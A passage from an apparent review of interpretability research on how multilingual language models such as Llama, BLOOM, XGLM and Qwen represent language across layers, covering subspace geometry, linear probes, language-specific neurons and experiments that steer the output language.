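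### Similar shapes, separate places

Layer 15 of Llama-2-7B is near the centre of the band of layers where the distance between languages is low. The languages overlapped in one plot of this layer and were separate in another. The separation is consistent with the low distance because Zhang and colleagues made both plots from the original hidden states, but matched the languages' means before measuring distance.

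Zhang and colleagues made similar plots for every layer of Llama-2-7B, BLOOM-7.1B and XGLM-7.5B, and report that languages occupy distinct regions in all of them, not just layer 15. Languages have more similar shapes in the band than in other layers, but they do not merge. This resembles XLM-R, where languages had similar shapes around different means in the middle layers.

Differences that remain after matching the means can also matter. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) improves models' judgements of whether statements in other languages are true by rotating a language's hidden states around their mean and then shifting them to the English mean. The shift alone gave 43% of the full improvement and the rotation alone gave 74%. These sum to more than 100% because the effects overlap. Matching the means does not change the orientation of a language's hidden states, though a low subspace distance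 would usually mean that less rotation is needed.

### Do the low-distance layers matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the low-distance band in XGLM-564M, layers 9 to 16, is the best place to apply their method, ShifCon. They trained a model with ShifCon at each eight-layer window they tested and compared average scores on three multiple-choice reasoning tasks. Scores were higher when the window overlapped more with the band.

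Layers 9 to 16 are the middle third of a 24-layer model, so the experiment can't distinguish between choosing layers by subspace distance and always choosing the middle third. XGLM-2.9B would have been more useful, because its band lies mostly before the middle.

The 30% figure also comes from task performance. Zhang and colleagues tried proportions from 0% to 100% in all three families and kept the one with the highest average benchmark score. So 30% is a good setting for ShifCon, but nothing in the geometry shows a boundary at the edge of the band. The method may also look slightly better than it is, because they chose the setting on the same benchmarks they used to report the results.

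A more informative experiment removed both shifts but kept ShifCon's contrastive learning, which trains the model to make the hidden states of translated sentences more alike and those of unrelated sentences less alike. The full method applies this training after shifting the hidden states of French text to the English mean, and the return shift later restores the difference between the languages. Without the shifts, the training acts on the original hidden states and can make translations more alike by reducing the difference between the language means.

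The researchers then gave the models mathematics problems in ten languages and used an automatic detector to check whether the answers were in the language of the question:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | XGLM-7.5B | BLOOM-7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ShifCon | 96.9% | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Without the shifts | 87.6% | 91.6% | 88.8% |
| Without contrastive learning | 96.6% | 97.3% | 95.5% |

Without the shifts, contrastive learning made all three models answer in the wrong language more often and lowered their average benchmark scores. It did little harm when the shifts protected the language means. Llama-2-7B averaged 42.2 without the shifts, 43.8 with ordinary fine-tuning on multilingual data, and 46.0 with the full method. Aligning languages in the middle layers was therefore worse than not aligning them, unless the model regained its language information afterwards.

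This is fairly good evidence that the low-distance layers carry language information that later layers use. It is less direct than changing the language signal in a fixed model, because training changed the weights and may have affected more than the language means. But the fall occurred in all three families, and the version with both shifts and contrastive learning is a reasonable control.

### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

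The ShifCon comparison covers models only up to 8 billion parameters, for lack of computing resources. Its only newer model is Llama-3-8B, which has the same band as Llama-2-7B. Later studies cover more recent models, but most measure position instead of shape.

Tezuka and Inoue also found that the mean positions of five languages in Llama-3-8B and other 32-layer models were far apart in the first layers, moved closer together in the middle and separated again at the end. How much they converged depended on the language. Dutch and Italian stayed near English even in the first and last layers, while Japanese and Korean remained partly separate even in the middle.

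For a different part of their study, Tezuka and Inoue looked at how much more similar translations were than unrelated sentences. From this, they judged that languages stop converging and begin to separate after layer 20. The low-distance band of Llama-3-8B ends at the same layer, so languages seem to begin separating again at about the same depth in both position and shape.

*CLaS-Bench* also found that languages separate late in the network, but it did not find that they start apart and then come together. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between language means fell steadily from the first layer and was lowest in layers 22 to 32. The choice of measure may explain the lack of early separation, because a large component shared by all languages would keep the cosine high in the early layers even if the rest of each mean were quite different. The evidence for late separation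 is therefore stronger than the evidence for early separation, at least for position.

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the hidden states of Qwen3-8B while it reasoned in English and 14 other languages. In this model too, the languages occupied separable regions at every depth examined, including the middle layers. Chinese, French, Spanish and German were closer to English than Hebrew and Bulgarian were.

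In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Holmström and colleagues place the peak of sharing between languages 29% to 43% of the way through the layers. In BLOOM, the peak was 42% to 60% of the way through. If these figures are right, languages converge earlier in Qwen3 than in BLOOM, but the figures for both families depend on the score that the researchers distrust.

ShifCon is also limited because it measures every distance from English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the shared regions in the middle layers mostly lean towards English, so English is a sensible reference. But two languages that are each 47 from English could be anything from 0 to 94 apart. In BLOOM, for example, French and Spanish might be much closer to each other than either is to English, and ShifCon's distances would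 not show it.

Sakajo and colleagues compared languages using both English and Chinese as the reference. They linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree according to how close their hidden states were, then counted the changes needed to turn one language's tree into another's. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B, German, Japanese and Indonesian had trees similar to the English ones, while Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw had quite different trees. The results were similar with Chinese as the reference, so the division between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages in these two models does not depend on measuring from English. However, the trees describe how tokens are arranged within a sentence, not the shape of a language's whole cloud of hidden states.

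## Can the language still be read from the middle layers?

Linear probes identify the language far better than chance in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models. How strong this evidence is depends on the probe's input. Some researchers average the hidden states across a sentence, while others use the hidden state of the last token or a random one, and the results differ more than we might expect.

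### Sentences and language means

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn examined Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048. They used 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At every layer, they averaged each sentence's token vectors, computed the mean for each language, and checked which language's mean each sentence was closest to.

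At layers 1, 8 and 16, more than 98% of the sentences in each language were nearest to their own language's mean. The lowest figure at any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish at layer 2. Figures for transcripts of TED talks were slightly lower, with a minimum of 92.1% for French at layer 3. On this test, the lowest figures were in early layers, not middle ones.

Martins and Dunn conclude that language outweighs content at every layer, but their test can't show this because finding the nearest language mean is in effect a simple linear probe. In the earlier toy model with three numbers per hidden state, the French and English means differ only in the first number, so every token is nearest to its own language's mean, even though language accounts for only 2% of the variance. To show that language outweighs content, we would need to know whether a sentence is closer to unrelated sentences in its own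 language than to its translations.

Martins and Dunn standardised the sentence vectors at each layer, which may also have favoured language. Standardising normally means rescaling every dimension to the same variance. In the toy model, this alone would raise language's share of the variance from 2% to a third.

### Two hundred languages

In a harder test, Martins and Dunn trained a logistic regression classifier (a standard linear probe) on about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences in each, and measured its F1 score on a held-out fifth of the data. F1 combines how many of a language's sentences the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that language. Averaged over all languages, F1 was 0.91 at layer 1 and between 0.88 and 0.90 at every other layer. Random guessing would score about 0.005.

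The score was 0.88 at both layer 8 and layer 16, so it had not recovered by the last layer. The small fall after layer 1 was uneven across languages. Of the eight languages Meta officially supports in this model, seven scored higher at layer 8 than at layer 1. Spanish, for instance, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The eighth, Thai, slipped from 1.00 to 0.99. The fall in the average must therefore come almost entirely from languages Meta doesn't officially support, such as Asturian, which fell from 0.88 to 0.84. The model may keep well-resourced languages distinct while blurring some of the others.

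Script explains part of the overall score. Thai is the only language in the dataset written in Thai script, so the classifier could get nearly every Thai sentence right by detecting the characters. Hindi scored only 0.74 to 0.77, because it shares the Devanagari script with several other languages and the classifier confused it with them. An average over 200 languages therefore mixes easy distinctions between scripts with harder ones within a script. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) raises the same concern about its own classifier, which might also mistake tokenisation or subject matter for language.

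Spanish and Portuguese are a better test because they share a script and much of their vocabulary, and both scored at least 0.93 in every layer. But the classifier might still be recognising common words that exist in only one of them, such as Portuguese "não". *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify which token a hidden state came from. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, with a partial recovery later. If language classifiers depended on recognising exact tokens, they should also do worst in the middle, but for Spanish they did best there. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because faint traces of a few common words may be enough to identify the language of a whole sentence.

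### Strings that could be Spanish or Portuguese

"Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is a correct sentence in both Spanish and Portuguese. Martins and Dunn collected 70 such strings, had native speakers confirm that they were ambiguous, and checked which of the parliamentary language means they were nearest to. The table gives the results for some of the layers:

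| Layer | Nearest to Portuguese | Nearest to Spanish | Nearest to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 8 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 11 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 13 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 32% | 68% |

Martins and Dunn describe a drift towards Spanish in the later layers. The drift isn't steady, since most strings return to Portuguese at layer 8. The last few layers are hard to interpret because at layer 15 every string was nearest to French, even those that a preceding sentence had made clearly Spanish or clearly Portuguese. A language mean from parliamentary debates is apparently a poor reference at that layer for short news sentences.

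It is safer to use only the layers in which at least 97% of the clear Spanish and Portuguese strings were nearest to the mean for their own language. From layer 4 onwards, there are seven such layers (4 to 8, 12 and 13). In six of them, most of the ambiguous strings were nearest to Spanish, so the preference for Spanish seems real. The model may have seen more Spanish than Portuguese, but the preference could also arise because the parliamentary text is European Portuguese, while Brazilian speakers checked the strings.

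Martins and Dunn also put a sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French before each string, then averaged the hidden states of the string alone. Only the context differed, so the string's script and words cannot explain any change in the average. The French context caused the largest shifts, moving the strings towards the French mean, especially in the middle layers. This shows that a token's hidden state carries information about the language around it as well as its own form. However, every published example for a given language uses the same opening sentence, so some of the shift may reflect that sentence's content rather than its language.

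The strings moved much less in the first and last layers. Martins and Dunn take this as a sign that those layers hold more language-specific information and so are harder to shift. A simpler explanation for the first layer is that the context has had only one attention step to influence the string.

### The jump after layer 0

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes on six models, covering 268 layers by their count. Two are Llama models, three are Qwen models, and the sixth is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They used 5,000 sentences per language to train the probes to identify whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese from the hidden state of its last token.

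At layer 0, before any attention, accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing. At layer 1 it was 93% to 100%, depending on the model, an average rise of about 76 percentage points. Kim and Lee infer that the first layer separates the languages and suggest that this is inherent in the architecture.

The jump probably has a more ordinary cause, which is that language information already in the sentence reaches the position the probe reads. At layer 0, the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. Attention in layer 1 gives it access to the earlier tokens, which clearly belong to one language or another.

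The layer 0 scores suggest that the last token was the same in all five languages. In OpenMath2-8B, one of the Llama models, the probe correctly identified 20% of English sentences, 40% of French ones and 40% of German ones, but no Spanish or Chinese ones. A probe that receives the same input for every sentence gives them all the same answer. Over five training runs, it would get exactly these scores if it answered English in one run, French in two and German in two. A shared full stop could explain the confusion among European languages, but Chinese uses a different one (。), which would have let the probe identify Chinese. The last token may therefore have been a padding or end-of-text token that the software added to every sentence.

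A reading averaged across tokens would start above chance, because even the lookup-table vectors of "La fleur est rouge" differ from those of "The flower is red". The choice of token also affects how early the language seems to emerge. Kim and Lee's probes reached 99.8% at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, while the probes in *CLaS-Bench* took 14 layers to pass 99% in the instruction-tuned version. The *CLaS-Bench* probes covered 32 languages and apparently read tokens from anywhere in the text, many of which would have had little context before them.

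### How accurate are the last-token probes?

The preprint's text reports an average accuracy of 99.8% for linear probes, but its table gives averages between 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and 96.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The 99.8% figure matches Llama's score at layer 1 and at the last layer. If Llama's average includes layer 0, its remaining layers average about 98.6%, which leaves little room for a dip in the middle layers.

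GPT-OSS-20B is an exception. The linear probe recognised only 71.6% of Chinese sentences on average and 59.2% at the last layer. This is odd because Chinese is the only one of the five languages with its own script, so it should be the easiest to recognise. A non-linear probe, which can draw curved boundaries between languages, reached 80.1%. This model may encode the language in a more complicated way, but the linear probe may also have needed more than the three passes through the data that Kim and Lee allowed.

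The abstract of the revised version, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), leaves out the 99.8% figure. It reports that the linear and non-linear probes differ by at most half a point in five of the six models, which agrees with the preprint's table. This is good evidence that a linear probe is enough for those five models. The abstract still reports the early jump, now as a range of 73.5 to 80.7 points, but describes it more cautiously, as language information becoming accessible after the embedding layer.

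### Do language directions match the vocabulary?

A linear probe learns one direction for each language. Kim and Lee compared these directions with each token's vector in the output layer and assigned the token to the language with the most similar direction. For each language, they then found the layer where it was assigned the most tokens and counted how many of those tokens were really in that language.

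For Chinese, the match was 16.43% in the three Qwen models, which were trained on a substantial amount of Chinese, and 3.90% in the two Llama models, which were trained on little. The preprint calls this 4.21-fold difference "structural imprinting" and argues that the mix of training languages shapes the geometry of the hidden states.

However, the models also have different vocabularies. If tokens were assigned to directions at random, the match for Chinese would equal the proportion of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary. A developer who trains on more Chinese is likely to include more Chinese tokens. The preprint doesn't compare its results with this proportion.

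The paper's table looks much like the result of random assignment. The Chinese direction received 23% of the vocabulary in Qwen2.5-7B and 67% in OpenR1-7B. If Chinese tokens were assigned to it first, the smaller group should contain a much higher proportion of them, but the proportion was 17.7% in one model and 15.9% in the other. The proportion of English tokens in the English group is similarly stable across the Qwen models, at 53% to 56%. The 4.21-fold difference may therefore reflect the vocabularies and very little about the hidden states. The revised abstract does not repeat this figure.

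The matches for Spanish, French and German are even lower, at 2% or less in every model. This is at least partly because Kim and Lee identified these languages by their accented letters. "Rouge" and "flor" have no accents, so they did not count as French or Spanish under this rule.

### Linear probes and nearest neighbours

Lopo and colleagues paired a linear probe with a test of how prominent the language is. For the second test, they stored 200 mean-pooled sentences in each of 204 languages and predicted a new sentence's language by a vote among the 256 stored sentences nearest to it. The vote uses ordinary distances and has no learned weights, so it works only if language noticeably affects which sentences are close together.

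They applied both tests to Qwen2.5-0.5B and to LaBSE, a Google model whose developers trained it to give translations the same vector in its last layer. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, on FLORES-200:

| Model | Test | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Linear probe | 94.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Nearest neighbours | 83.7 | 55.3 | 71.7 |
| LaBSE | Linear probe | 95.1 | 94.2 | 70.9 |
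| LaBSE | Nearest neighbours | 88.4 | 78.9 | 3.9 |

In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the linear probe scored less than 3 points lower than in the first layer, while the nearest-neighbour score fell by 28. Language was almost as recoverable as in the first layer, but much less prominent. The hidden states of translations were also most alike in the middle layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, against 0.59 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. Languages that were more similar to the others in the middle layer tended to be harder to identify with the nearest-neighbour test (correlation −0.43).

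The two tests gave very different results for LaBSE. In its last layer, a sentence's language could hardly be identified from its neighbours, but the linear probe still scored 70.9 across 204 languages. Pooling mattered here too, as the linear score dropped to 30.0 when Lopo and colleagues used the vector of LaBSE's special sentence token instead of the average.

Unlike at the end of LaBSE, language still affects distances considerably in the middle of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the score of 55.3 is more than a hundred times chance. The effect was weaker on NusaX, a dataset of mostly regional languages of Indonesia, where the nearest-neighbour score fell from 65.8 in the first layer to 25.1 in the middle and recovered only to 29.4 in the last. The linear probe's score also fell more on this dataset, from 95.6 to 87.1. As with Asturian in Llama 3.2 1B, low-resource languages seem to be the hardest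 to tell apart in the middle layers.

Martins and Dunn say their results directly contradict earlier studies, which placed language-specific information in the first and last layers. Their results do contradict the view that the middle layers contain no information about the language. But Chang and colleagues, whom they cite for the older view, had already found that each language in XLM-R keeps its own mean representation in the middle layers. Most of the earlier work shows only that language identity becomes less prominent there, and a linear probe is poorly suited to detecting that change. Martins and Dunn come close to this position when they propose that layers express language identity "more or less strongly".

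The language signal is also likely to survive because layers only add to the hidden state, so language information from the first layer remains unless later updates happen to cancel it. Ordinary language models are not trained to cancel it, and even LaBSE, which was trained to do something similar, succeeded only in part.

### Single tokens

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) found a clearer dip by making the task harder. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the hidden state of one randomly chosen token per sentence, using the languages found in both BLOOM's training data and a public web corpus.

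In the fully trained BLOOM-560M, which has 24 layers, accuracy was only 57% at the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. We would expect a low start from single tokens, because many of them exist in several languages and have received little context by then. The later fall ends within layers 10 to 17, where Zhang and colleagues found the smallest differences in shape between languages in the same model. Accuracy showed a similar pattern in BLOOM-7.1B and in a small model that Riemenschneider and Frank trained themselves.

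They conclude that language-specific information diminishes in the middle layers. However, their classifier was trained on only 80 sentences per language, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers. With so few examples, a classifier can learn a strong signal much more easily than a faint one. The dip in accuracy could therefore mean that the language became less prominent, and a classifier with more data might have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Averaging over a sentence also makes a faint signal easier to learn, because it cancels much of the variation between words. This may be why the accuracy of the pooled linear probes hardly dips.

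The comparison is not exact, because BLOOM, Llama and Qwen differ in other ways besides the method researchers used to read the language from their layers. Running all three methods on one model, with the same languages and the same number of examples, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method alone.

### What a successful probe leaves open

High accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that probes can extract a good deal of information even from random features. This is especially a problem for language identification, because French and English sentences use different tokens, so their average vectors would differ even in an untrained model that gave each token a random vector. An untrained attention layer would also pass a rough mixture of earlier tokens to the last one, and might well produce a jump like Kim and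 Lee's. Neither they nor Martins and Dunn report results for an untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from what the models learned.

Another check is the control task, in which researchers give each token an arbitrary label and test whether the probe can learn those labels too. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) recounts that probes often can, because hidden states contain a lot of information about which token they came from. A probe that does well on arbitrary labels may just be memorising words.

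Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* tests this by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring the change in the model's performance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full procedure. Researchers first confirm that the property is present, then remove it and look for a drop in performance. The drop should be larger than the drop from removing the same amount of random information, and performance should return when they add the property back. LEACE removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label while changing the vectors as little as possible.

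Two studies have used LEACE to remove language identity, and in both the removal had little effect on the task. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) examines models that match captions to images. In one of them, MetaCLIP-2, a probe identified a caption's language, out of 13, with 99.8% accuracy. After LEACE, the probe's accuracy was 3% to 5%, but the model's success rate at finding the right image changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, about as much as when the researchers removed 12 random directions.

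*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed language identity from the sentence vectors of E5-large-instruct, then used the vectors to match sentences with their translations. The F1 score changed by less than 0.01 on more than half of 28 datasets. It improved a lot on a few, in one case from 0.283 to 0.500, presumably because language differences had been making the vectors of translations less similar.

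These tasks reward a model for ignoring the language, so the results do not carry over to text generation, where a model has to continue in the right language. The ShifCon experiments gave fairly good evidence that Llama-2, XGLM and BLOOM use language information from their middle layers when they generate text. But the direction a probe finds may differ from the one the model uses. In *CLaS-Bench*, probe directions scored 48.6 at switching the output language of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 84.5 for differences between language means. Probe directions worked about as well as mean differences for English, at 95.7, but scored only 14.5 for Arabic and 9.0 for Greek.

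## Which layers hold neurons tied to particular languages?

A linear probe can draw on every number in a hidden state, so its success doesn't show which parts of a layer respond to language. Several groups have instead counted the individual feed-forward neurons in each layer that respond mainly to one or a few languages. Most find many such neurons in the later layers and few around the middle. They disagree about the first layers, partly because they choose the neurons by different rules.

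### Choosing neurons by how often they fire

Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing on a token if its activation, the number it produces, is above zero. For each neuron, they measure the proportion of tokens on which it fires in each language, then divide these proportions by their sum so that they add up to 1. The neuron's score is the entropy of the result:

LAPE = −Σ p′_k log(p′_k)

Here p′_k is the normalised proportion for language k, and LAPE stands for "language activation probability entropy". A low score means the neuron fires mostly on text in one or two languages.

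Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens, 9% of English ones and 6% of Chinese ones. Dividing each rate by their sum, 75%, gives 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, which have an entropy of 0.64. A neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in each language has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three languages.

A neuron that fires on 0.6%, 0.09% and 0.06% of tokens would also score 0.64, even though it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues exclude such neurons by requiring a firing rate above a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model, which is 51.5% in Llama-2-70B. They then select the neurons with the lowest entropy, about 1% of the total, and assign each to every language in which it passes the threshold.

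The 1% quota applies to the whole model, so a layer's count depends partly on how selective the neurons in other layers are. The rule also doesn't measure how strongly a neuron activates. A neuron whose activation is always above zero gets the maximum entropy, even if that activation is ten times higher for French than for English.

### Choosing neurons by how well they predict a language

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) identified language-specific neurons by the size of their activations. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each text, and ranked all 3,000 texts by this average. For a good French neuron, the French texts rank at the top.

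Kojima and colleagues use average precision to score each neuron's ranking of texts from highest to lowest activation. Going down the list, they note at each French text what proportion of the texts so far are French, then average these proportions. If two French texts rank first and third out of six for one neuron, its score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If they rank fifth and sixth for another, its score is (1/5 + 2/6)/2 = 0.27. But the second neuron separates French perfectly, because its activation is lowest for the French texts. They therefore select the 1,000 neurons with the lowest scores for each language and the 1,000 with the highest.

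They also use a broader definition of a neuron, which also covers the attention part of each layer, as Li and Yanaka (2026) point out in *NeuronMoE*. By that definition, Llama-2-7B has 1.36 million neurons, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000.

### The layers of Llama-2 and BLOOM

Tang and colleagues list how many neurons they assigned to each language in every layer. The table below sums these counts across languages and groups the layers into quarters by normalised depth. A neuron assigned to two languages counts twice.

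| Model | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2-70B | 27% | 7% | 22% | 44% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2% | 97% |

The three Llama-2 models have very similar distributions of language-specific neurons across their layers, although the largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest. In Llama-2-70B, the second of 80 layers has about 7,000 of these neurons, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. The representations of a sentence and its translations were most alike in the layers with few language-specific neurons.

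The early cluster's position depends more on layer number than on normalised depth. At all three sizes, the first two layers hold more than 80% of the language-specific neurons in the first quarter of the model. Two layers are 6% of the depth of Llama-2-7B but only 2.5% of the depth of Llama-2-70B. If the cluster processes incoming tokens, a deeper model may not need more layers for it.

In Llama-2-7B, the ten consecutive layers with the fewest language-specific neurons are layers 3 to 12, which have 194 in total. The low-distance band (layers 11 to 20), where languages have the most similar shapes, has 687.

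Tang and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language. If they selected 1% of the neurons at each size, the average selected neuron belongs to 1.43 languages in the 7B model, 1.49 in the 13B model and 1.51 in the 70B model.

Kojima and colleagues report that language-specific neurons cluster in the first and last few layers of XGLM, BLOOM and Llama-2, and conclude that the pattern is the same for every language and model. They summarised the neurons' layer positions by fitting a beta distribution, whose density at normalised depth x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1). If a is below 1, neurons cluster at the start of the model, and if b is below 1, they cluster at the end.

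For the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, b is below 1 in every case, which indicates a consistent cluster in the late layers. The early cluster, indicated by a below 1, varies by model and language. It appears for all six languages in XGLM. In Llama-2-7B, it appears for Chinese (a = 0.48) and Japanese (0.60) but not for German (1.06), French (1.37) or Spanish (1.76). The German neurons in all three BLOOM models also cluster only in the late layers, with a between 1.74 and 2.14.

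Script may be part of the reason, since early layers could identify Chinese from its characters more easily than they could distinguish French from Spanish. Yet Tang and colleagues assigned 220 neurons in the first layer of Llama-2-7B to French and only 108 to Chinese. The two results are compatible if many of the 220 respond to both French and Spanish. Such a neuron can have low entropy, but its activation won't be consistently higher on French texts than on Spanish ones.

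### Why the two studies disagree about BLOOM

Tang and colleagues assigned only 27 neurons to any language in the first half of BLOOM-7.1B, and none in the first four layers. Kojima and colleagues found clusters of language-specific neurons in the early layers for most languages in the 560M, 1.7B and 3B versions. The two studies tested different sizes of BLOOM, so model size could explain the difference, but their rules for selecting neurons could also explain it on their own.

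The firing threshold is the same for every layer, so if neurons in BLOOM's early layers fire on only a few tokens in any language, none of them can pass, however selective they are. The quota can also exclude neurons outside the late layers, because very selective late-layer neurons can fill the 1% and leave no room for moderately selective ones elsewhere. Average precision has no firing threshold, so a neuron that fires on 5% of French tokens and on nothing else could still score well.

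Averaging over a text also makes faint signals easier to detect, as it does for probes. If a neuron is only slightly more active on French tokens, the French texts may still have the highest average activations, but the neuron would fire at nearly equal rates in every language and so have high entropy.

Kojima and colleagues also include neurons whose activation is lowest for the language in question, and these affect which language BLOOM generates. They had BLOOM-1.7B generate text from only a start marker while they held its Chinese neurons at levels typical of Chinese text. When they held only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons at those levels, 1% of the texts were in Chinese, compared with 89% when they held only the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. Applying both rules to BLOOM-7.1B would show how much of the disagreement comes from the rules.

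### Newer models

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy method in *Language Arithmetics* to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of the multilingual Aya Expanse, using 21 languages. In all four models, the language-specific neurons were mostly in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, most were in layers 17 to 28 (counting from 0), with only small peaks near the start.

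The location of language-specific neurons probably did change between Llama-2 and Llama-3.1. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) applied the entropy method to both models with the same six languages. It found clusters at both ends of Llama-2-7B but only in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, also found late clusters for Spanish and Chinese in three models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They suggest that instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) removes the early cluster, since their models were instruction-tuned and Llama-2-70B was not. But instruction tuning is not necessary for the late-only pattern, because BLOOM and the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo models in *Language Arithmetics* showed it without such tuning.

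Li and Yanaka used average precision on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and found nearly all the Greek, Turkish and Hungarian neurons in the second half of the model, as in the other recent studies. English differs, with 322 neurons in layer 0, compared with 21 for Greek and 8 each for Turkish and Hungarian. Li and Yanaka counted 342 English or Greek neurons in layer 0 but only 7 in layer 10, and they conclude that neurons cluster at both ends whatever the language. This seems to contradict the other studies, but most of the neurons they counted in layer 0 are English.

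The entropy method can't confirm the early English cluster because it selects so few English neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selects 61 neurons for English, 269 for French, 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-2-70B, with 836 for English and about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages they tested. They suggest that the dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own.

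The rule itself may be the cause. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, including negative values. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons it identifies have a negative average activation on English text, so a rule that counts only positive values would miss them. Setting these English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to their average level for other languages raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats per token, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about three-quarters. Changing the English neurons identified by the entropy method had no measurable effect.

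### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit to count. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to avoid this problem. Researchers train it to rebuild a vector h from inside the model as a weighted sum of a few directions:

h ≈ Σ a_f d_f + b

Each direction d_f is called a feature, and its weight a_f is zero or positive. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a typical autoencoder has tens of thousands of features or more, but only hundreds are active at a time.

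*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) selects features by entropy and finds the language-specific ones mainly in the middle to late layers. Gurgurov and colleagues also cite an experiment in which changing one feature switched the output language, which worked best in the same layers. They describe this agreement as coming from entirely different methods. The methods do examine different units, but the first study uses the same entropy rule, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

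### Switching neurons off and on

The jumbled description of Everest mentioned earlier came from a larger test. Tang and colleagues switched off each language's neurons in Llama-2-70B and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. In a separate test, they raised the activations of a language's neurons to their average for text in that language and measured how often the model replied in it.

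| Language | Normal grade | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Replies in the language, normally | Replies in the language, neurons raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 87% | 99% |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 73% | 90% |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 81% | 93% |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 60% | 97% |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 40% | 99% |
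| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 79% | 100% |

The neurons matter, but they aren't always specific to one language. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French ones did. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons.

Kojima and colleagues set both groups of neurons to a language's typical levels and generated text from a start marker. Averaged over six languages, the proportion of texts in that language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M and from 12% to 93% in BLOOM-1.7B, both smaller multilingual models, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama-2-7B. The increase in Llama-2-7B was larger when the prompt asked for a translation into a "target language" without naming it, with German output rising from 0% to 66% and Chinese from 1% to 76%.

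Activating a language's neurons usually did not override an explicit instruction to use another language. When Llama-2-7B was instructed to use German, activating its French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese neurons produced the corresponding language at most 3% of the time. The exception was an instruction to use Japanese, where activating the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time.

Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions in one language while switching off that language's neurons and boosting those of another. The model answered in the second language 55% of the time at the best setting, and 43% of the time when they only boosted neurons. In another test, they switched off the English neurons, and the model switched mainly to Spanish and French. Setting the activations to zero wasn't enough to cause this, so they set them to −1. That makes sense if some of the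 English signal lies in how far activations are below zero.

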